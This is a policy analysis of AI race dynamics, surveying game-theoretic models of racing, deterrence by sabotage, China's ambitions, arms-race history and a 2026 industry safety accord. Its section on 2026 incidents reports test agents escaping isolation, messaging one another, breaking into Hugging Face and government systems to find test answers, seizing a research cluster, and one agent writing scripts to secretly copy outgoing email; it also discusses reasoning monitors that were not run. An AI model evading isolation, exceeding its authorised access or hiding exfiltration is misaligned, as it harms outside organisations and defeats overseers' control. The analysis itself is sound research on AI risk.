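A government that hears another country promise dominance may spend more, hurry its developers and accept risks it would otherwise have refused. The leader may then do the same. Estimates of how long a lead will last usually assume that the rival's effort won't change in response. Critics of racing think this reaction can reduce a country's security by more than the lead increases it, and several economists and political scientists have built models that show what the argument depends on.

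### A race between two teams

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on precautions. With two teams, it works as follows:

1. Each team has a skill level, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
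3. The team with the higher c − s wins, so caution costs speed.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if the other team's AI works. The number e measures enmity. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth just under s − Δ to the follower, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower stays behind as long as

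s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety, s, to its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), or to 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and the highest enmity, 1, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is only 0.5, the same lead gives a safety of 0.6 and a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the two teams are level, neither takes any precautions.

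That last result is extreme because, in the model, any increase in caution reduces speed by the same amount. In practice, safety work sometimes helps a developer compete. The White House complains that unpredictable AI systems are hard to use in defence, so a more reliable system should sell better there.

### What rivals can see

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be safer if they know less. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

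| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of skill (μ) | No team knows any skill level | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little by cutting corners, because it can't tell whether that would change the result. Knowing every team's skill can improve or reduce safety, because teams that discover a wide gap feel less pressure to cut corners, while teams that discover they are close take fewer precautions.

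Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, apply the model to states and add luck. If one state's skill minus safety exceeds the other's by d, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m·d)).

They call m the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly an advantage affects the chance of winning. An advantage of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, and more than 99 per cent when m is 10. They find that it is safer for both states to see each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, unless the race is very decisive, which in their main illustration means m above about 6.

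If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, openness about progress helps most in the early years of a technology and may become dangerous once everyone can tell how much work remains. They offer the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. They became secretive as a bomb began to look feasible. The spread of the war weakens the example, because it would have made scientists secretive anyway.

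In another version of the model, the loser also runs dangerous tests. Each state's precautions then partly protect its rival, so each has less reason to take them. Each state chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner could cause a disaster, assuming that both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is at its highest and neither state knows its own skill. This version describes frontier AI better, because every leading developer tests models whose abilities it does not yet know.

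### Holding a lead and trying to gain one

In the model, a larger lead gives the leader more room for safety (s = Δ/e), which supports Anthropic's premise that companies skimp on testing in a close race. But the model assigns each team's skill by chance, whereas governments try to increase theirs, and rivals can respond.

If a leader is 0.6 ahead and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If the leader then announces a great national effort and frightens the follower into a crash programme that narrows the gap to 0.2, the chance rises to 80 per cent. A follower that wants to go from 0.6 behind to 0.6 ahead has to pass through the point where the two are level and neither takes precautions. Catching up is therefore more dangerous than staying ahead, even if the follower intends to be careful once it leads.

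The methods a country uses to extend its lead can also increase enmity. If export bans and talk of dominance widen the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raise enmity (e) from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

A very large lead can be dangerous if the follower is hostile enough. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races between states, a moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that related work finds a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A desperate government may gamble on a system it cannot control rather than accept certain defeat. The simple formula leaves this out because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause harm.

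### Competition inside the leading country

A national lead over China does not stop American companies from racing one another. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) applies his model of rising danger and safety learning to three laboratories in one country. Each chooses what share of its compute to use for making models more capable. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three.

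Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory accepts it. For N racing laboratories the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), π is the prize's share of the industry's value (a half), and κ is how strongly an earlier finish improves the odds of winning (0.075). At that value of κ, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With three laboratories, the formula gives 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. A rule that slows every laboratory equally leaves the odds unchanged, so the industry as a whole would accept a delay that cut the danger by only 0.25 per cent.

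| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Months from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two race | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three follow a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Three follow a common rule without a time limit | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

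The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set κ so that racing laboratories would choose to spend half their compute on research, so these figures do not show that real laboratories race this fast. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it describes something close to a halt. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 per cent instead, the common rule would still cut it to about 4 per cent. The model leaves out revenue from customers along the way, which might make companies less eager to hurry. It also leaves out foreign rivals, which would make a purely American rule harder to defend.

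The number of laboratories matters for national capacity. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic because the Pentagon had other suppliers, but in Gan's model each extra competitor makes the others hurry. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an industry with a fixed pool of resources, where splitting the pool among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. The paper also finds that above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think that mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public laboratory could help in some circumstances.

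This behavior can be rational for firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the conditions in which it happens the "suicide region". If a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, a firm that holds back still faces the catastrophe and also gives up the prize.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two firms would stop. They begin with remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach.

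In one model, a firm keeps improving its technology while the proportional gain in profit exceeds the chance of disaster. In one example, profits grow with the technology at a rate of 0.3, while the chance of disaster starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If firms split the market equally whatever they do, they stop when the technology reaches about 1.0. If being ahead also wins a firm a larger share, they may continue to about 3.5.

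The two firms do stop, however, as long as each sees immediately when the other has stopped. If they find out too slowly, or have too little trust in each other's rationality, both may carry on until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make the outcome worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh find that knowing a rival has stopped helps firms cooperate, because it makes stopping safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that information about rivals' capabilities can make racing worse, because a firm has reason to hurry if it knows a rival is only slightly behind. Inspectors could therefore try to confirm that a laboratory has halted training without publishing how good its models are. The main weakness of Fudenberg and Koh's model is that firms that stop can never start again, whereas a real laboratory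 could resume the next day.

### A racing experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed decisions by 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as competing technology companies. In each round a player chose Safe development, which advanced the company by 1 step, or Unsafe development, which advanced it by 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending the game. The player who had gone further then won a prize of 100 units, but could lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

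The researchers had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often with a 90 per cent maximum than with a 60 per cent one, and that people's general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The clearest pattern they found when they then looked for others was imitation. In their fullest analysis, a player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing it next.

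The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The pattern disappears among players who had just chosen Unsafe.

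Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how people would have behaved without competition. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while a serious AI accident could harm everyone. People playing online for small sums may also behave differently from a company's board or a government. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that only reckless people race, because the opponent's behaviour predicted unsafe choices better than a player's own willingness to take risks.

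### The security dilemma and the Manhattan Trap

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state responds, and both may end up worse off even though neither planned to attack. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. With frontier AI, the two are hard to tell apart. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox, but a hostile agency could use the same model to break into computers.

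*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that satellites can photograph missiles, but tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often misleading, so two governments can reach different conclusions about who is stronger. The paper describes three dangers of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The country that starts the race may lose it, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI whoever wins.

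Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a related argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, but the same assumption makes racing dangerous. If it is true, China has a strong reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it succeeds. A system powerful enough to defeat China could also do great damage if its makers lost control of it, and would concentrate dangerous power in the hands of whoever ran it.

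They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if confident that the other would too. Suppose, for example, that a government's payoff is 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. If racing alone is worth 3, it should hold back when it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. If racing alone is worth 5, it should race whatever the other does.

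The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely a winner is to keep control of its AI. If the prize is worth 6 when the winner keeps control and nothing otherwise, racing alone is worth 3 at a 50 per cent chance of keeping control and 5 at a five-in-six chance. By raising that chance, better safety research can make racing more tempting. Gan finds the same effect among companies, which in most of his examples speed up enough to offset 26 to 34 per cent of the gain from more productive safety research.

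Both governments may also overestimate what winning would bring. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would necessarily gain a decisive advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Trump's slogan that "whoever wins AI wins" makes a pause harder to sustain, because it signals to China that losing would be intolerable.

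### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that rivals would try to stop a state's bid for dominance, and propose to make that threat a source of stability. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to building a dominant AI could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the rival's data centres. Because every state would expect this response, they argue, none would attempt to dominate. They recommend building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance how states would escalate.

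Critics at RAND called the comparison with nuclear deterrence misleading, because under this proposal a state would threaten to attack a project that has not yet hurt anyone, rather than to retaliate after an attack. A government might strike because of a faulty estimate, like the CIA's estimates of the Soviet bomb. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubted that states could see a rival's progress well enough to act in time, or be confident that sabotage would work.

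Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear limits, and that states will have the means and motive for sabotage whether or not anyone endorses it. Their prediction is probably right, but it doesn't show that the result would be stable. A threat of sabotage is also least reliable against a small or hidden project. Large American data centres are easy to find, so the country with the most compute would have the most to lose.

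### Is China racing?

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The commission assumed that a rival had similar ambitions, but Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

China's official plans mostly support them. The "AI+" policy of August 2025 focuses on using AI in industry, science and public services. It aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China's leading companies also spend far less than American ones.

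Other evidence, however, suggests that China is competing to build frontier AI. In a 2017 national plan, China set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek says it is trying to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. Zhang Yiming of ByteDance wants to overtake Claude. Chinese companies have also worked hard to obtain American chips and model outputs.

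This evidence shows that several Chinese companies want to reach the frontier and that the government wants to use AI widely and rely less on foreign suppliers, but not that the state is leading a rush to build superintelligence. Low spending is weak evidence of restraint, however, because China cannot buy the chips it would need to match American spending. A government that intended to race later might act much the same today.

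American policy has probably strengthened China's efforts to develop its chip industry. In May 2024, a year and a half after the United States imposed its main export controls, China set up a state semiconductor fund with about $47 billion, more than either of its two earlier funds. The controls cannot be the only cause, since China set up the first of these funds in 2014. An American Manhattan Project for AI, meant to win a race with China, would carry a similar risk on a larger scale because it could persuade Beijing to start that race.

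### The hydrogen bomb and the missile gap

The first Soviet atomic test in August 1949 forced the United States to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the first atomic bombs. That October, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. On 31 January 1950, Truman decided to go ahead. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

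American restraint probably would not have stopped the Soviet Union from building a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov had started work on one in 1948, well before Truman's decision, and later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But the physicist Herbert York, who directed an American weapons laboratory in the 1950s, argued that the United States could safely have waited, because it already had a large stock of atomic bombs and could have built a hydrogen bomb soon after detecting a Soviet test. If York was right, holding back carried little risk even against a rival that was certain to continue. His argument would be weaker for AI, because a rival's success might remain secret.

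During the "missile gap", the United States wrongly believed it was behind the Soviet Union in missiles. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. In 1961 American officials learned that it had four, while the United States had about 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think better information would have prevented dangerous haste.

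That is only partly convincing, because the United States kept building missiles after it learned the truth and had about a thousand a few years later. Money, military careers and election promises sustained the programme. The Soviet Union responded by putting missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, so the American attempt to enlarge a real lead contributed to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Khrushchev had exaggerated Soviet strength to frighten his opponents, and an AI company that wants subsidies or looser rules may also have a reason to exaggerate a foreign rival's progress.

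Scholars disagree about whether arms races cause wars. In 1979 Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes involving great powers. Of the 28 that took place during an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Critics replied that he had counted the world wars many times, once for each pair of countries, and Paul Diehl found a much weaker connection when he corrected for this. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite later research which found that most arms races are associated with a higher risk of conflict, but that nuclear build-ups and races between bitter rivals are not. States also arm because they already expect a war, so even a strong correlation would not prove that arming causes war.

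These studies mostly count weapons of known types. A race to invent AI could do harm without any war, because the makers may not be able to control what they invent. Evidence that arms races rarely lead to war would therefore not show that an AI race is safe.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers of control:

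1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator examines them.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model it does not slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speed as before, but it can still reduce the danger by increasing safety work. If every laboratory raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. The laboratories would also raise the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about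 4 per cent.

A voluntary promise by one company would also help less than a rule for all. If one of the three laboratories almost stopped its capability research, the other two would only cut the share of compute they spend on it from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

The model may underestimate the accord's effect because it leaves out the harm an accident does to the company responsible. A serious failure can bring lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, and OpenAI paused training in 2026 after dangerous incidents, though no rule required it. An outside auditor who finds a problem could cause similar delays, especially if the public learns of it, but the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results.

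Early evidence suggests that competition has continued as before. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released flagship models in November, about six weeks after signing the accord. They must have started work on them long before the accord, so the releases of 2027 will be a better test. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but a private agreement to limit research could break competition law. Any limit on the pace of research would therefore probably have to come from the government, which has so far promised to keep the country ahead.

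## Failures of the leader's own systems and policy that pays for safeguards

Haste is most dangerous when nobody yet knows how a new system will fail. Frontier developers are the first to find out, because they train models with abilities no earlier model had, and they have to guess which precautions those models need. A follower can read the leader's incident reports before its own models reach the same point. In 2026, being first began to harm American developers, as well as organisations that had no part in their experiments.

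### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) were supposed to work in isolation but found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Some broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to look for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

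The test contributed to this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Training had taught the agents to keep trying, and they rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm. OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the staff who handled a related incident in early July did not know how significant this was.

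OpenAI's agents also reached government systems. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that Australia opened a forensic investigation after one agent read non-public files and wrote others to an internal government server. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity and was searching some 50 petabytes of data for more. The company said the Hugging Face incident was still the worst it had found.

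On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The institute found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

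### What the incidents cost

| Developer | What it stopped | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training by trial and error of its latest models intended for release | two weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of that kind | still on hold on 26 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | announced 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | from September until 1 October |
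| OpenAI | The planned release of a new model | reported in September |

Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the first of these pauses, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported Anthropic's. Both pauses covered some of the company's training. The cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters.

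OpenAI wrote of "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but published no figure. It moved staff to security and safety work and said that many projects would stay paused until it had moved them to better protected systems, starting with safety research. Anthropic also assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Gizmodo dates that move to early April, almost four months before Anthropic disclosed its incidents, so the disclosures did not cause it.

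Outsiders had to deal with the consequences of experiments they had no say in. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 episodes in which the company lost control of agents during testing, according to AndreyEx's *Калифорния подала в суд на OpenAI* (2026). No court has yet ruled on that allegation. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, though these were not confirmed break-ins.

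The incidents are weak evidence that the models want to harm people. The models were looking for test answers, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The incidents also don't show that people have permanently lost control of AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke of "significant loss of control events" in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing for several days. But it stopped the tests and locked away the main model once it found out.

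Amodei, who was arguing for slower development, wrote in September that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. People have already started to blame AI for unrelated faults. When computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and America's aviation regulator in November, the homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity.

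Chinese developers publish much less about their testing than American ones, so the incidents also cannot show that American developers are more careless. Some of the harm was avoidable, however. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version of that system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the controls and instructions used in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

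### Abiri's case against deregulating to win

In "Mutually Assured Deregulation," Abiri gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the idea that a country should drop safety rules now, win the race, and write rules later from a position of strength. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if extra speed produces a durable lead, safety rules slow developers appreciably, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than hurried deployment removes.

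He argues that a lead would not last. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9.3 billion, yet the gap between their models' test scores kept shrinking. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in about two years, which helps countries that are behind, and developers openly released about two-thirds of 2023's foundation models. A country that drops its rules therefore takes on permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

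The best reply is that even a few months can be valuable, as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox showed. Abiri also overstates how permanent the sacrifice is, because a legislature can restore a rule it has dropped, although it cannot recall a dangerous model that a company published in the meantime.

On the second premise, Abiri collects examples of regulation that saved time. Firms that tried out new products under the supervision of Britain's financial regulator got authorisation 40 per cent faster than others. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. IBM took 58 per cent less time to clear outside data for use after it adopted common standards for recording where data comes from.

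These examples show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but most do not compare good regulation with no regulation. A survey he cites on investors' desire for clear rules covered digital assets, not AI. In a counterexample from his own account of China, Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months while officials assessed it. A similar wait for every American model would last as long as the low estimate of the entire American lead, though developers could continue their research in the meantime. OpenAI complained in 2025 that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation. That is a fair point, but it supports a single national rule at least as well as it supports having no rules.

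The events of 2026 strengthen Abiri's argument about delay. OpenAI skipped monitoring for one set of tests and then lost weeks of training. A rule requiring this monitoring would probably have made the company faster that summer.

Defenders of the third premise argue that the stronger side deters attack, and that an early lead in AI brings further advantages in intelligence and cyber operations. Abiri answers that unregulated AI would help hostile states with cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, spread the ability to make biological weapons later, and eventually produce systems that nobody controls. Some evidence already suggests that the leader's own products help its adversaries. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people in China, Russia and Iran had used Claude for hacking, surveillance and fraud, according to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat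 China* (2026).

A more specific reply is that safeguards can stop defenders from using AI models to respond to an attack. When attackers broke into OpenCode, a programming tool, in October 2026, its engineers asked AI models to analyse the malicious code. The models refused because the code triggered their safety filters. In Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026), David Sacks says that Hugging Face had the same problem in July. This is a real drawback, but OpenCode overcame it without anyone removing the filters for the public, because OpenAI admitted the company to a programme that gives verified defenders less restricted models.

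Trump's argument that rules would let China win also assumes that China would keep its pace if the United States slowed. The scholar writing in Business Standard disagrees and cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who likens America to a speedboat and China to a water-skier behind it. As in Gan's catch-up equation, an American slowdown would slow China only to the extent that China's progress comes from copying.

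### Growth against the risk of catastrophe

Economists have studied how fast a society should go when a technology brings both growth and danger. The Stanford economist Charles Jones gives a simple answer in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Suppose AI raises consumption by a rate g each year but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as g is greater than δ × v, so society should stop when

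v = g/δ.

Jones sets g at 10 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, so g/δ is 10. He puts v for Americans today at about 6, which is below 10, so they should begin. As they get richer, v rises, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The stopping point depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption at the end, compared with the start | Total chance of extinction |
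|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5 and the society should never start. With γ at 2, even unlimited consumption would justify a one-off risk of at most one in seven, because there is a limit to how much people can benefit from consuming more. But if medical progress from AI halved the death rate and people did not discount the future, those alive today would double their expected years of life and might accept a one-off risk of up to 50 per cent. Counting people not yet born strengthens the case for caution, because they would lose far more from extinction.

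Jones's model has no foreign rival, but its formula can be used to estimate the effect of one. Suppose half of the yearly risk came from a Chinese programme that would continue regardless. Stopping would then remove only 0.5 percentage points of yearly risk, so with γ at 2 the United States would run AI for 11 years instead of 4.5, and the total risk would rise to about 10 per cent. If safety research instead halved the risk of all AI programmes, the formula would also give 11 years, but with a total risk of about 5 per cent. That is slightly more than the original 4.4 per cent because society would use most of the improvement to run AI for longer, though it would also end up three times as rich.

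In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly industries should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. In their model, people become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, but some industries cannot stop using it if one happens. They find that adoption should start slowly and then speed up. If the damage grows in proportion to productivity, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly at first. Most of its benefits lie in the future, so society gives up relatively little by waiting to learn whether it is safe.

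Suppose, as a simplified example, that waiting a year to adopt a technology costs 1, that there is a 10 per cent chance the technology is dangerous, and that the year will reveal whether it is. If a disaster would cost 30, waiting saves 3 on average and is worthwhile. If users could easily return to the old technology and a failure cost only 5, waiting would save 0.5 on average and they should adopt at once. If a disaster would cost society 30 but a company would bear only a quarter of that, waiting would save the company 0.75 on average, so it would adopt at once.

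The case for waiting also depends on learning something in the meantime. OpenAI discovered how its agents behave by running them, and it would have learned little from a year without tests. That favours small, closely watched trials over both a complete halt and rapid adoption.

### Directing innovation at safeguards

A government can also change which technologies arrive first. In a 2022 paper, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues called this differential technology development and recommended delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. In AI, technologies that reduce risk could include tools that monitor agents, programs that fix software flaws before attackers find them, and narrow scientific models that people can use instead of more dangerous general ones.

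Speeding up safeguards is the easier half, because a country can do it without a rival's consent. The main difficulty is telling the two kinds of technology apart. The training methods that made chatbots more polite and obedient also made them far more popular with customers, which helped pay for stronger models. Safety training can also have unexpected effects. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email, though it never ran them. The company suspects that the behaviour came from training the model to resist malicious instructions.

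Companies tend to spend too little on safety research because it also benefits competitors and, as Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, much of its cost comes upfront. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, wants governments to make leading developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they jointly own. This insurer could pay for research that helps all of them, but only if it can judge risks with hardly any history.

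A general subsidy for compute is a less reliable way to buy safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

- p = B · X_p^β is performance, where X_p is the compute spent on it.
- s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ) is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, where X_s is the compute spent on safety.

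A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how much each goal benefits from more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Cheaper compute for everyone therefore improves safety only if θ is less than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer starts with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. If θ is 0.5, doubling its compute raises that chance to 83 per cent, but if θ is 2, doubling lowers it to 74 per cent. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI. The Hugging Face incident suggests θ is not small, since more capable agents found more ways around the controls.

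Governments can also subsidise one developer and not its competitors. The results then depend on who gets the money:

| Who gets cheaper compute | Effect on safety |
|---|---|
| One developer, by a small amount | Often negative when capable systems are hard to make safe |
| One developer, by a very large amount | Positive, because rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to be careful |
| The more productive developer | Better than helping its rival if θ is high enough, though giving no subsidy may be better still |
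| A developer that takes safety much more seriously | Better than helping its rival if only the winner can cause a disaster |
| A developer that takes safety slightly more seriously | Often negative |

Subsidising the careful developer can backfire because its rival cuts corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them. A very large subsidy works only if the developer cares mainly about winning. A developer that wants the most capable system for its own sake would spend some of the money on going faster.

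That subsidy would also be hard to provide. It would have to outweigh both the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies invest and whatever China spends, and it would leave the government with a single supplier. Paying directly for safety work avoids the problem, as long as the developer does not move its own safety spending elsewhere. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer cheaper compute in return for a fixed level of safety.

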